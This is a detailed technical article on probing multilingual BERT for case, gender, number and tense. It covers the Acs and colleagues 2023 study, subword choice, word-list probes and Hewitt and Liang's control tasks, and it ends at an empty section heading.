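# Probing multilingual BERT for morphosyntactic information: methods, confounds and what the probes can show

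## Multilingual BERT, grammatical features and probes

Multilingual BERT (mBERT) is a neural language model that Google released in 2018 alongside BERT, its English counterpart. Google trained it on Wikipedia text in 104 languages, mainly by having it predict words hidden from a sentence. The text had no grammatical labels marking a word as a noun, as plural or as the subject of a verb. Researchers probe mBERT to find out whether it learned to encode such properties anyway. These properties are morphosyntactic, meaning that they show in the form of a word and often depend on other words in the sentence. To test for one, researchers take the numbers that the model computes for a word, train a small classifier (the probe) on them, and check whether the probe can predict, for example, that the word is plural.

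### From a sentence to vectors

mBERT's input units are subwords, pieces of words from a fixed list. An algorithm called WordPiece builds the list before the model's own training begins. It starts from single characters and keeps merging sequences that often occur together until the list reaches a set size, so common words end up whole and rare ones have to be assembled. To split a new word, the tokenizer takes the longest listed piece that matches the beginning of the word, then the longest that matches what remains. The Hungarian word *házakban*, "in the houses", could come out as *ház* (house), *-ak* (plural) and *-ban* (in). That would be a lucky split. WordPiece goes by frequency alone, and its cuts can fall anywhere.

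Multilingual BERT (mBERT) uses one list of subwords for all 104 of its languages. Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues (2023), in *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models*, put its size at 118,000. Other papers give 110,000 or 120,000, and *DunbaaBERT* (2026), a paper on Urdu language models that uses mBERT for comparison, lists exactly 119,547. That last figure fits the model's size best, because each subword has a vector of 768 numbers, and 119,547 times 768 is about 92 million, the size Acs and colleagues report for the table of subword vectors. One useful effect of sharing the list is that "DNA" has a single entry for both English and Chinese, as Wu and Dredze note in *Beto, Bentz, Becas* (2019).

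Words with many endings break into more subwords. In the sentences that Acs and colleagues collected, words averaged 1.9 subwords, while the inflected words they wanted to probe averaged 3.1. A probed word therefore usually has several vectors, and the researcher has to pick one or combine them.

The model starts from the 768 numbers stored for each subword and adds two more vectors of the same length, one for the subword's position and one for which of two text segments it belongs to. The sum enters a stack of 12 layers. Each layer computes a new 768-number vector for every subword, mixing in information from the others by a step called attention. For subword *i* the layer computes a query vector q_i, and for every subword *j* a key vector k_j and a value vector v_j, all by multiplying the incoming vectors by matrices whose entries come from training. The weight of subword *j* in the new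 vector for *i* is

α_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / 8) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / 8)

and the output for *i* is the sum of all the v_j, each multiplied by its weight. Twelve of these "heads" run side by side on vectors of 64 numbers (the 8 is the square root of 64). The layer then joins their outputs back into 768 numbers and passes them through a small feed-forward network. Models with this design go by the name of transformers.

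The sum covers the whole sentence, to the left and right of each subword. In "I read your letter yesterday", the vector for *read* can include information from *yesterday*, so it can differ from the vector for *read* in "I read a letter every day". A sentence of ten subwords yields 120 vectors, ten at each layer, and every probe takes its input from these vectors. Below, a word vector is the list of numbers that one layer produces for a word in its sentence, and a dimension is one of the 768 positions in that list.

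### Training by masked prediction

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes how the model is trained. A program picks 15% of the subwords in a text at random, replaces 80% of those with a special mask symbol and 10% with a random subword, and leaves the rest unchanged. At each picked position, the model assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the weights to make the original subword more probable. The model is also trained to predict whether the second of two stretches of text followed the first in the source, which is true of half the pairs.

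Training a model to predict hidden words could lead it to encode grammar. Suppose *den* is hidden in the German sentence *Die Frau sieht den Hund*, "The woman sees the dog". German has several words for "the", and only *den* fits here, because *Hund* is masculine, singular and the object of the verb. A model that assigns high probability to *den* and low probability to *der* or *dem* needs something in its vectors that functions like "masculine, singular, object". The training method alone is not enough to determine whether this resembles a grammarian's categories.

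mBERT keeps the recipe and changes the text. Its training program sampled small Wikipedias more often than their size warranted and large ones less often. Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, stress what the setup left out: the input carries no marker for its language, and no part of the training explicitly pushes a sentence and its translation towards similar vectors.

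XLM-R (XLM-RoBERTa) often appears beside mBERT in probing studies. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, trained it on 100 languages using masked prediction, without mBERT's next-sentence prediction task. They used 2.5 terabytes of web pages instead of Wikipedia, and a vocabulary of 250,000 subwords, so that words break into fewer pieces. The base version has 12 layers and 768-dimensional vectors, like mBERT, and a larger version has 24 layers and 1,024-dimensional vectors.

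The change of training text matters most for languages with small Wikipedias. Conneau and colleagues found that BERT models trained only on the Swahili or Urdu Wikipedia did about as well as a model with random weights on XNLI, a multilingual test of whether one sentence follows from another. They concluded that mBERT relies heavily on transfer between languages for these languages. Much of what mBERT encodes about Urdu grammar may therefore come from languages with bigger Wikipedias. They also found that XNLI accuracy fell from 71.8% to 67.7% when they increased the number of training languages from 7 to 100 without enlarging the model.

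### Case, gender, number and tense

Most probing work on mBERT's morphology concerns four features. Case marks a noun's role in its sentence, such as subject or object. Gender sorts nouns into classes, number separates singular from plural, and tense shows when an event happens. Languages differ in which of these they mark and how many distinctions they make. Hungarian and Finnish have no grammatical gender, but the Hungarian noun data of Acs and colleagues include 18 cases.

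In *Die Frau sieht den Hund* ("The woman sees the dog"), the article *den* takes its masculine gender from *Hund*. It would change to *das* if the noun were *Pferd* ("horse"), which is neuter. Linguists call it agreement when one word's form varies with the features of another. The verb also agrees with its subject, so *sieht* would become *sehen* if the subject were plural.

Reversing the sentence gives *Der Hund sieht die Frau*, "The dog sees the woman". The article of *Hund* changes from *den* to *der*, but *die Frau* looks the same as it did as the subject. This use of one form for two cases is called syncretism. English verbs have it too, as in *put*, which is both present and past. Syncretic forms are useful for probing because the word alone does not determine the answer. If a probe reads the case of *Frau* correctly in both sentences, the information in the vector must have come from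 the surrounding words.

### What Universal Dependencies records

Labels for the probes come mostly from Universal Dependencies (UD), a collection of sentences that annotators have marked up by one scheme across languages. Version 2.9 covers 122 languages. Each word gets a line of its own with its word class, its features, its head (the word it depends on) and the name of the relation between the two. With the features cut down to the relevant ones, the German sentence looks like this:

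| No. | Word | Word class | Features | Head | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Die | determiner | Case=Nom, Gender=Fem, Number=Sing | 2 | determiner |
| 2 | Frau | noun | Case=Nom, Gender=Fem, Number=Sing | 3 | subject |
| 3 | sieht | verb | Number=Sing, Person=3, Tense=Pres | none | root |
| 4 | den | determiner | Case=Acc, Gender=Masc, Number=Sing | 5 | determiner |
| 5 | Hund | noun | Case=Acc, Gender=Masc, Number=Sing | 3 | object |

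Nom is the nominative, the case of subjects, and Acc is the accusative, the case of direct objects. The head column defines a tree with *sieht* at the top. *Frau* and *Hund* attach to *sieht*, and each article attaches to its noun. The distance between two words in the tree is the number of links between them. *Die* and *den* are three places apart in the sentence but four links apart in the tree. Probes for syntax are trained to recover these distances.

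UD has over 130 feature labels, most of which occur in only a couple of languages. Of the 55 languages that UD, mBERT and XLM-R have in common, Acs and colleagues could build probing data for 42. They excluded Chinese, Japanese and Vietnamese because UD had too little morphosyntactic annotation for them, and the remaining set is strongly skewed towards European languages.

### How a probe works

A probing task is a combination of language, word class and feature, such as English, noun and number. The researcher first freezes mBERT's 178 million weights so that training a classifier does not alter the model under study. Next, the researcher runs annotated sentences through the model and stores the vector of one noun from each, paired with its UD label, singular or plural. Finally, the researcher trains a small classifier on these pairs and tests it on nouns that did not occur in the training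 set.

A probing classifier should be tested on words it did not see in training, because one trained on *houses* could memorise that the word's vector goes with "plural". Acs and colleagues trained on 2,000 sentences per task, tested on 200, and made sure that no target word appeared in both sets. Scores also need to be compared with a baseline. If three quarters of the nouns are singular, a classifier that always predicts "singular" is right 75% of the time without using any vectors. Stricter baselines include control tasks, in which each word receives a random label.

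Some experiments described as probing do not fit this description. Pires and colleagues called their experiments "probing", but in most of them they fine-tuned all of mBERT on a labelled task, so the results reflect what the model can learn from further training as well as what it already encodes.

Probing for grammatical features predates BERT. In *What's in an Embedding?*, Köhn (2015) trained linear classifiers to predict part of speech, case, gender, number and tense from word vectors in seven languages. A linear classifier scores each class with a weighted sum of the vector's numbers plus a constant, then picks the class with the highest score. Köhn chose this kind of classifier partly because it shows how the vectors are arranged in space. If "past" has the highest score at two points, it also has the highest score everywhere on the straight line between them, because each score along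 that line is a weighted average of its values at the two ends. Each class therefore occupies a single region without dents or holes, and high accuracy means that, for instance, the past-tense forms lie together in one such region.

Those older vectors were static. Because *put* had the same vector in every sentence, no classifier could get its tense right every time. Köhn estimated the resulting upper limit on accuracy by giving each word its most frequent label. This limit doesn't apply to mBERT, whose vectors change with context.

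In the same year, *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes* (Gupta, Boleda and colleagues, 2015) applied a similar method to facts rather than grammar. It used a standard regression model to predict attributes such as a country's population from the vector of the country's name. Dieuwke Hupkes and colleagues later called such tools "diagnostic classifiers" in their work on recurrent networks, and the name is still used alongside "probe".

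### Recoverable, easy to extract, used

A high probe score is easy to overinterpret. If a probe classifies English nouns as singular or plural with 95% accuracy, this could mean that grammatical number is recoverable from mBERT's vectors, that it is easy to extract from them, or that mBERT relies on it when predicting words. Each of these claims needs its own kind of evidence.

Recoverability is the easiest to show. The vectors for *house* and *houses* differ, so a powerful enough classifier with enough examples could memorise which vectors belong to plurals. mBERT's training also favours vectors that preserve word identity, since a tenth of the subwords selected for prediction are left unchanged and the model has to reproduce them. A classifier can therefore, in principle, recover anything that the word form determines, whether or not the model represents it in any interesting sense.

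Ease of extraction depends on how complex a classifier must be, and how much training data it needs, to predict a feature accurately. A linear classifier trained on fifty examples might reach 95% accuracy on one set of vectors, while another set might require a deep network and many thousands of examples for the same accuracy. Most people would say that only the first set encodes the feature, but researchers disagree about how to quantify this difference.

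Neither kind of evidence shows that the model uses the feature. The vectors could encode number as a by-product that no later computation uses. Finding out requires an intervention, such as changing the part of the vector that carries number and checking whether the model now prefers *sing* where it preferred *sings*. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) make the same distinction in *The Grammar of Transformers*, a systematic review of 337 articles on the syntactic abilities of transformer models, and have some evidence for it. Of the 147 studies that used probes, 85% reported success, at similar rates for every kind of grammatical phenomenon, but results from tests of the models' predictions differed clearly between phenomena. If probe success tracked use, the two patterns should be more alike. The reviewers acknowledge that publication bias may inflate the 85%.

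### mBERT's place in the literature

The review also shows that research is concentrated on BERT and English. BERT alone accounts for 30% of the results in the review's database, and BERT with its variants for 58%. mBERT is among the four most studied models, but only 20% of the studies use multilingual models exclusively, and another 14% use them alongside monolingual ones. English is the only language in 69% of the articles. Such narrow coverage is a poor basis for general statements about grammar, particularly since Graichen and colleagues found that accuracy rose by about 7 percentage points with each step up a scale of how well digital resources support a language.

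Probing has declined, with studies of models that, like BERT, read context on both sides falling from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023. Graichen and colleagues link the drop to Yonatan Belinkov's 2022 critique, in which he argued that probes often reveal more about the classifier or the dataset than about the model. The critique may not explain all of it, because interest in the whole topic peaked in 2022 and research was moving to GPT-type models, which read only the preceding context and which few people have studied with classic probes. Most probing work on mBERT dates from 2019 to 2023, before or during this shift. mBERT is still used as a point of comparison, as in *DunbaaBERT*, but newer studies of grammar in multilingual models mostly look at its successors.

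## Classifiers that read grammatical features from word vectors

In 2023, Acs and colleagues published the largest study of grammatical features in mBERT's vectors. They built 247 probing tasks in 42 languages, trained a separate classifier for each, and ran the same tasks on XLM-R and several simpler systems. The classifiers averaged 90.4% accuracy with mBERT's vectors as input. A small network trained from scratch on only the probing data reached 85.0%, about five points lower.

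### From treebank to task

Acs and colleagues used four features (case, gender, number and tense) and four word classes (nouns, proper nouns, adjectives and verbs). Of the 16 possible pairs, all but tense on nouns and tense on proper nouns occur in at least one language. No language has all 14. Russian has 13 tasks and English has two, noun number and verb tense. Noun number is a task in 37 languages, while adjective tense is a task only in Estonian. The classifier chooses between two labels in 60% of the tasks, three in another fifth, and four or more in the rest.

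Each task has 2,000 training sentences, 200 test sentences, and 200 development sentences for choosing settings and deciding when to stop training. Sentences are 3 to 40 words long, and each has one target word with one label. The rule against shared targets applies to word forms, so if *read* is the target in a training sentence, it cannot be the target in a test sentence, whatever its tense, although it may appear elsewhere in the sentence.

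They also capped the imbalance between labels at 3:1 by discarding examples of common labels and dropping any label with fewer than 200 occurrences in a language's treebanks. Under this rule, always answering with the most common label scores only 41.0% on average. The rule also excludes rare labels, so the Finnish task includes only 12 of the language's 15 noun cases.

A test set of 200 sentences is small. The standard error of an accuracy *p* measured on *n* sentences is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, or about 2 percentage points for 90% accuracy on 200 sentences. Acs and colleagues averaged ten training runs per task, which reduces the variation due to random starting weights but not the variation due to which sentences are in the test set. A gap of two or three points on a single task is therefore weak evidence of a real difference, while averages over dozens of tasks are much steadier.

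### From sentence to label

Suppose the target is the Hungarian *házakban* ("in the houses") again, with the lucky split into *ház*, *-ak* and *-ban*. The correct label is the inessive, the case for being inside something. mBERT yields 13 vectors for each subword: the one that enters the first layer, and the outputs of the 12 layers. The probe takes only the vectors of the last subword, *-ban*, and blends them into one:

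x = Σ_i w_i x_i, with w_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_m exp(s_m)

Here x_0 to x_12 are the 13 vectors and s_0 to s_12 are trained numbers. The exponentials keep the weights positive and make them add up to 1. Next comes a hidden layer of 50 units:

h = max(0, A x + b)

A is a 50 × 768 matrix, b holds 50 constants, and the maximum applies to each of the 50 results separately. Without the maximum, the classifier would be linear. A final matrix and set of constants turn h into 18 scores, one per Hungarian case, and the classifier picks the case with the highest score.

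The trained parameters are easy to count:

- layer weights: 13
- hidden layer: 768 × 50 + 50 = 38,450
- output for 18 cases: 50 × 18 + 18 = 918

This adds up to 39,381 parameters, and a task with two labels needs 38,565. The paper rounds to 40,000. Almost all of the parameters are in A, whose size depends on the length of mBERT's vectors.

Even this small probe has about 19 parameters for every training sentence, enough to memorise a good deal. The training and test sets share no target words, so memorising words doesn't help on the test. Training stops when results on the development sentences stop improving, after 22 passes through the data on average. Acs and colleagues also tried training all of mBERT along with the probe. This reached at best 89.2% accuracy, compared with 90.4% for the frozen model, and took 80 times as long. Adjusting more than 170 million weights seems to bring no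 benefit with only 2,000 examples.

The layer weights w_i were nearly equal. Across all the mBERT tasks, the largest weight was never more than 2.22 times the smallest. The probe therefore uses close to an unweighted average of the layers, so its accuracy reflects all the layers together rather than any one layer.

### Which subword to use

In *házakban* the last subword, *-ban*, contains the case ending but not the plural marker, *-ak*. A probe can still read number from the vector of *-ban*, because attention has mixed in information from *-ak* and the rest of the sentence. How well this works is an empirical question. The usual convention was to use the first subword of each word instead, following Devlin and colleagues, who did so when they tested BERT on finding names in text.

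*Subword Pooling Makes a Difference* (Ács, Kádár and Kornai, 2021) compares nine ways of getting a single vector for a word split into several subwords, using sixth-layer vectors and 14 morphological tasks in six languages. On Finnish noun case, which has 12 labels, a probe on mBERT's first subword was right 33.0% of the time and a probe on the last subword 90.7%. Following the convention of probing the first subword would therefore suggest that mBERT barely encodes Finnish case. Averaged over the 14 tasks, accuracy was 72.0% with the first subword and 87.0% with the last.

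The best method overall was a small extra network that assigns a weight to each subword. It averaged 87.5%, half a point more than taking the last subword, but nearly doubled the trained parameters to 77,000. For mBERT, it gave the last subword the highest weight in 83.7% of the test words.

Arabic noun case was the only one of the 14 tasks in which the first subword did better than the last, with 76.5% against 73.3%. Ács and colleagues suggest that because modern Arabic often drops case endings, the best clue may be a preceding preposition, which is closest to the first subword. They say their sample is too small to settle this. The same pattern appears with XLM-R, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

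All the languages in this comparison mark most of their grammar at the ends of words. Swahili marks much of its grammar at the front, as in *kitabu* ("book") and *vitabu* ("books"), so the first subword might well work better there. The 2021 study suggests trying Swahili, but suitable data did not exist. In the larger study, Acs and colleagues used the development sentences to choose between the first and last subword for each task, and the last was better in 98% of tasks.

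### Accuracy by feature and word class

The table gives average accuracy in percent for each combination of feature and word class, over all the languages that have it.

| Feature | Word class | mBERT | XLM-R | Character LSTM | fastText | Stanza |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case | adjective | 87.6 | 90.5 | 77.9 | 70.3 | 93.3 |
| Case | noun | 88.8 | 91.4 | 78.9 | 72.7 | 90.6 |
| Case | proper noun | 87.5 | 89.3 | 78.8 | 68.4 | 89.1 |
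| Case | verb | 88.5 | 90.9 | 80.3 | 78.9 | 90.1 |
| Gender | adjective | 87.6 | 86.3 | 83.4 | 80.3 | 91.9 |
| Gender | noun | 87.2 | 88.6 | 78.9 | 80.9 | 90.0 |
| Gender | proper noun | 75.6 | 76.5 | 64.2 | 69.0 | 70.4 |
| Gender | verb | 88.0 | 88.5 | 87.8 | 87.0 | 86.7 |
| Number | adjective | 96.4 | 97.1 | 91.7 | 89.1 | 96.3 |
| Number | noun | 93.5 | 95.1 | 88.9 | 90.1 | 94.2 |
| Number | proper noun | 89.2 | 90.1 | 81.2 | 78.4 | 78.7 |
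| Number | verb | 95.8 | 97.0 | 95.1 | 95.2 | 95.7 |
| Tense | adjective | 98.0 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 98.0 |
| Tense | verb | 91.7 | 94.1 | 90.7 | 90.9 | 91.1 |
| All tasks | | 90.4 | 91.8 | 85.0 | 83.3 | 91.4 |

Comparing scores between rows is risky because the rows cover different sets of languages and different numbers of labels. Number scores higher than case partly because the classifier usually has only two labels to choose from. Comparisons within a row are more reliable.

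The character LSTM is the most informative baseline. An LSTM is a network that processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a memory of earlier items. This one processes the sentence letter by letter in both directions, and its output at the first or last letter of the target word goes into the same kind of 50-unit classifier. All its weights start random and are trained only on the 2,000 sentences. It has about as many parameters as the probe, so its score estimates how well a network of this size can do on the probing data without pretraining.

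Compared with this LSTM baseline, mBERT's vectors cut the error rate from 15.0% to 9.6%, a reduction of a little more than a third. The LSTM beat mBERT or XLM-R on only 8 of the 247 tasks, and never by much. For the gender, number and tense of verbs, however, the gap between mBERT and the LSTM is a point or less. On verb number, mBERT scores 95.8% and the LSTM 95.1%, so mBERT's high score alone is not strong evidence that it encodes number. Verb endings tend to mark number explicitly, and 2,000 examples are enough to learn them. The gap is larger for nouns, adjectives and proper nouns, and for case it is eight to ten points in every word class, including verbs.

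The LSTM differs from mBERT in architecture as well as in pretraining, so the performance gap between them does not isolate the effect of pretraining. Acs and colleagues also ran checks with randomly initialised models and linear probes, which the next section covers with the control tasks.

fastText removes the sentence instead of the pretraining. It supplies one fixed vector per word form, which it builds from the word's character sequences after training on large amounts of text, and the same type of classifier works on top. It trails mBERT by 7.1 points. Its strengths and weaknesses against the LSTM fit the grammar rather well. On noun case, which changes from sentence to sentence, the LSTM leads by 78.9% to 72.7%. On noun gender, which belongs to the word and stays the same everywhere, fastText leads by 80.9% to 78.9%, and on the gender of proper nouns by 69.0% to 64.2%. mBERT has both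 context and pretraining, and beats both baselines on all of these.

Stanza, a toolkit for linguistic analysis, provides a comparison with ordinary supervised training. Its tagger was trained on the UD treebanks, which for Czech contain more than 2 million words. It reached 91.4%, excluding the six tasks in Albanian, which it does not support. A probe with 2,000 labelled sentences came within a percentage point of this. That is probably the study's best result for mBERT, especially since the test words may have appeared in Stanza's training data but could not have been targets in the probe's.

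The scoring, however, puts Stanza at a disadvantage. A probe for number always outputs one of the available labels, whereas Stanza analyses the whole sentence and can leave number out. In 8.3% of cases, the correct value did not appear in Stanza's analysis. This might partly explain why Stanza did poorly on proper nouns, though Acs and colleagues do not examine that.

XLM-R outperformed mBERT in 13 of the 14 rows, and the difference was statistically significant in five. The two models performed about equally on most Germanic and Romance tasks, while XLM-R did better on most Slavic, Semitic and Uralic tasks. Acs and colleagues attribute XLM-R's advantage mainly to its larger vocabulary.

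High scores on features like case, gender and number are common in the wider literature, and these are among the easier parts of grammar for such models. In a regression that Graichen and colleagues fitted to 1,577 published results, accuracy was about 20 percentage points higher on agreement and similar phenomena than on argument structure (which participants a verb takes and in what roles).

### Why Slavic case and gender gain most

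mBERT's largest gains over the character LSTM came on Slavic case and gender. Slavic languages typically have three genders and six to eight cases, and a single ending often serves several of them. The Russian ending *-a* marks the nominative singular in *kniga* ("book") but the genitive singular in *stola* ("of the table"). *Okna* can be "windows" or "of the window", depending on a stress that Russian spelling does not show. A classifier cannot go from the ending to the case without information about which declension the noun belongs to, and for a form like *okna* it needs the rest of the sentence as well.

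With 2,000 sentences and no repeated target words, the LSTM has little chance of picking this up. mBERT was trained on a whole Wikipedia for each language. Acs and colleagues think it may have formed a general representation of case and gender, and they note that Slavic is one of the largest families among the training languages, with ten or more members. But the large amount of Russian text could explain the Russian results without any contribution from Czech or Polish, and accuracy within one language cannot separate the two explanations. The patterns of gains look most alike between neighbours, such as Ukrainian and Belarusian or Czech and Polish, and reflect the historical branches of the family less clearly, which hints at something other than shared ancestry.

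### The hardest tasks

Ten tasks had the lowest accuracy averaged over mBERT and XLM-R:

| Task | mBERT | Character LSTM | Stanza | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic proper noun, gender | 58.4 | 53.7 | 59.2 | 64.7 |
| German proper noun, case | 66.6 | 64.6 | 71.5 | 68.8 |
| Icelandic adjective, gender | 67.5 | 64.7 | 82.1 | 70.4 |
| Arabic adjective, case | 65.8 | 64.2 | 81.6 | 72.2 |
| German proper noun, gender | 70.4 | 53.5 | 78.6 | 69.1 |
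| Albanian noun, case | 69.0 | 67.8 | – | 71.8 |
| Latin adjective, case | 69.7 | 63.0 | 81.0 | 71.8 |
| Irish noun, gender | 71.2 | 69.5 | 80.0 | 72.4 |
| Dutch proper noun, gender | 70.2 | 62.9 | 65.0 | 74.8 |
| Hindi proper noun, gender | 70.4 | 60.9 | 68.0 | 75.2 |

All ten concern case or gender, and half of them concern proper nouns.

German nouns rarely change their form for case, and the articles that mark it often have the same form in several cases (syncretism). This makes case hard to predict even for common nouns, where the mBERT probe scores 72.9%. Proper nouns are harder because they often have no article. In *Maria sieht Peter* ("Maria sees Peter"), only the word order suggests who sees whom. UD also tags every word of a longer name as a proper noun, so the target in *Angela Merkel* could be either word.

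Arabic adjectives usually follow their noun and take its case, so context should help a model predict an adjective's case. There are exceptions, however. The form for "bigger" or "biggest" does not agree, and when an adjective stands before its noun, the noun can be in the genitive while the adjective is not. The adjective's written form gives little indication of its case, since Arabic writing normally omits the short vowels that distinguish most case endings. Acs and colleagues suspect that this is too much to learn from relatively few examples. Stanza reaches 81.6% with more labelled data, which supports their explanation.

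The paper lists Icelandic gender without explaining it. Syncretism is probably part of the explanation for adjectives. *Góðum* ("good") is the dative singular masculine and also the dative plural of all three genders, so the gender has to come from the noun. Stanza again does far better than the probe, 82.1% against 67.5%, which suggests that mBERT's vectors lack information that the text contains, or hold it in a form that a small probe cannot extract from 2,000 examples. For proper nouns, however, Stanza reached only 59.2%, about the same as mBERT. The sentences may not contain enough evidence of gender, or the labels may be unreliable, and in either case a low probe score is weak evidence about mBERT.

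### Probing words without their sentences

*LINSPECTOR* (Şahin, Vania and colleagues, 2020) has 15 main tasks, which cover 24 languages and present single word forms without a sentence. The forms come from UniMorph, a database of inflection tables extracted from Wiktionary, and each task has 7,000 training, 2,000 development and 1,000 test examples. The tasks include identifying case, gender, number, tense, mood, voice, person and possession, and deciding whether a string is a real word.

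In a task with isolated words, each word must have only one correct answer, so the researchers removed every form that allows several values of the feature. They give as an example the German *Teilnehmerinnen* ("female participants"), which can be accusative, dative or genitive. About 5% of the forms in the tables are ambiguous in Finnish, compared with about 26% in German, where no gender tasks remained after the filtering.

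Şahin and colleagues built a second set of tasks from UD sentences, with the ambiguous forms left in. On German case, a classifier using fastText vectors was right 95.1% of the time on the filtered word list and 56.8% on the words from sentences. ELMo, a contextual model that came out shortly before BERT, scored 53.4% when it processed each word alone and 80.8% when it processed the sentence. For Finnish case, ELMo scored 97.9% on words alone and 98.0% with the sentence. The word list makes German case look nearly solved for vectors that carry no context because it leaves out the forms that need context.

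The drop from 95.1% to 56.8% reflects more than ambiguity. The word lists also include forms without the feature, such as verbs in a task on case, and these are easy to spot. But the sentence-based tasks let the same word appear in both training and test data, which should have raised their scores.

The word lists do not inherit a treebank's subject matter or its surplus of singular nouns, and they suit static vectors and the input layer of a model. Researchers still use them. *Multilingual Pretraining for Pixel Language Models* (2025), for example, applied the tasks layer by layer to models that process text as images. The sentence-based design suits mBERT better because the model processes words in context.

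Acs and colleagues kept ambiguous forms and took every example from a sentence, which makes their tasks more realistic. The tasks may still test the use of context less than one would expect, because only 6.5% of words in the treebanks of their 42 languages are ambiguous for the four features. An average over all words therefore mostly reflects words whose form alone determines the answer.

Shapiro, Paullada and Steinert-Threlkeld (2021), in *A multilabel approach to morphosyntactic probing*, trained one probe per language to predict all the features of a word at once. For newer models, *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) reports logistic-regression probes in 23 languages on Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, with a separate probe for each feature and language. The input to these probes is the sum of the vectors of all subwords in the text, not the vector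 of a target word. Such a probe can predict a feature correctly without linking it to any particular word, so its accuracy is not comparable with that of the mBERT probes.

### A mostly European sample

Acs and colleagues describe their data as covering ten language families. Six of these are groupings within Indo-European (Slavic, Romance, Germanic, Baltic, Indic and a remainder that includes Greek and Irish), and they supply 212 of the 247 tasks, or 86%. The other four are Basque, Semitic, Turkic and Uralic. Languages spoken mainly outside Europe (Arabic, Hebrew, Turkish, Hindi, Urdu, Persian, Armenian and Afrikaans) supply 25 tasks. The set includes no Bantu, Dravidian or Austronesian language.

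The paper calls the small number of non-European tasks an important limitation. Slavic languages account for 79 tasks, nearly a third, and mBERT's gains over the character LSTM are largest there, so a sample with fewer of them would probably show a smaller average advantage. Languages with large treebanks also tend to have large Wikipedias, so 90.4% probably overstates mBERT's performance across all 104 languages it supports. Since hardly any of the sampled languages mark these features mainly with prefixes, the preference for the last subword may also partly reflect the sample.

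Probing datasets could now cover some more languages. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025), a benchmark of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical detail, uses UD version 2.15, which covers 168 languages, compared with 122 in the version Acs and colleagues used. This will not help with languages that mBERT was not trained on, and many small treebanks could not supply 2,400 sentences with the required spread of target words. Smaller training sets would admit more languages, but accuracy in the study fell with fewer training sentences, so the new scores would not be directly comparable with the old ones.

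## Control tasks, selectivity and other baselines

A powerful probe can score well by memorising each word's label, without relying on anything that plural nouns, for example, have in common. To find out how much a probe can memorise, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained the same probe on a second task unrelated to grammar and measured how well it did.

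### Random labels for words

A control task keeps the inputs and label set of the linguistic task but assigns each word type a random label. Hewitt and Liang built one for part-of-speech tagging in the Penn Treebank, a collection of annotated English newspaper text with 45 fine-grained word classes. They drew a tag for each word type independently, with probability proportional to the tag's frequency, so the overall mix of labels stayed about the same. If *the* draws the tag for plural nouns, it keeps that tag in every sentence of the training and test data.

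Nothing about English makes *the* a plural noun. To get the control task right, a probe has to recognise the word from its vector and remember the label that goes with it. Selectivity compares the two accuracies:

selectivity = accuracy on the linguistic task − accuracy on the control task

A highly selective probe predicts grammatical labels well but memorises arbitrary labels badly, so its success on grammar is more likely to come from regularities in the vectors.

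Dependency edges need a different design. Here the probe has to predict, for each word, the position of its head in the syntactic tree. Sentences differ in length, so a fixed position cannot serve as a word's random label. Instead, Hewitt and Liang drew one of three rules for each word type: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. "Dogs chase the old cat" might come out like this:

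| Position | Word | Actual head | Rule drawn for the word | Head in the control task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dogs | 2 (chase) | last word | 5 |
| 2 | chase | none (root) | – | not scored |
| 3 | the | 5 (cat) | itself | 3 |
| 4 | old | 5 (cat) | first word | 1 |
| 5 | cat | 2 (chase) | itself | 5 |

### What the control tasks showed about common probes

Hewitt and Liang tried this on the first contextual layer of ELMo. For part-of-speech tags, they compared a linear classifier with networks that have one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units. For dependency edges, they used a bilinear classifier in place of the linear one. It scores word *j* as a possible head of word *i* by h_j · A h_i plus a constant, where h_i and h_j are the word vectors and A is a trained matrix, and picks the word with the highest score.

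The table gives accuracy in percent for some of these probes. "Default" means no limit on the probe's complexity.

| Task | Probe | Setting | Linguistic task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tags | linear | default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Tags | linear | dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| Tags | linear | rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Tags | one hidden layer | default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
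| Tags | one hidden layer | dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| Tags | one hidden layer | 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Edges | bilinear | default | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Edges | bilinear | dropout | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| Edges | bilinear | weight decay | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
| Edges | one hidden layer | default | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Edges | one hidden layer | dropout | 93.8 | 93.1 | 0.7 |
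| Edges | one hidden layer | weight decay | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |

With default settings, the linear probe and the one-hidden-layer probe reach 97.2% and 97.3% accuracy on part-of-speech tags, but the one-hidden-layer probe scores more than 20 points higher on the control task. It can memorise arbitrary tags for most of the vocabulary, so its score on the real tags is weaker evidence about ELMo. The linear probe's score is stronger evidence that ELMo's vectors contain information about word classes, because it uses the same vectors and reaches nearly the same accuracy with much less capacity to memorise.

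Hewitt and Liang report a selectivity of 16.7 for the default bilinear probe in their text, but their results table lists 16.7 for the version with dropout and 6.6 for the default. The 6.6 is almost certainly right, because another table in the paper lists 6.7 for a default bilinear probe on the same layer. The simple probe's advantage on dependency edges is therefore much smaller than the text suggests.

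Selectivity can't be compared between tasks, and it doesn't measure how many points of accuracy "come from the model". When predicting dependency edges, the one-hidden-layer probe did slightly better on the arbitrary rules than on real syntax. This is probably partly because remembering which of three rules applies to a word is easier than remembering which of 45 part-of-speech tags it was assigned.

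### Which limits on the probe helped

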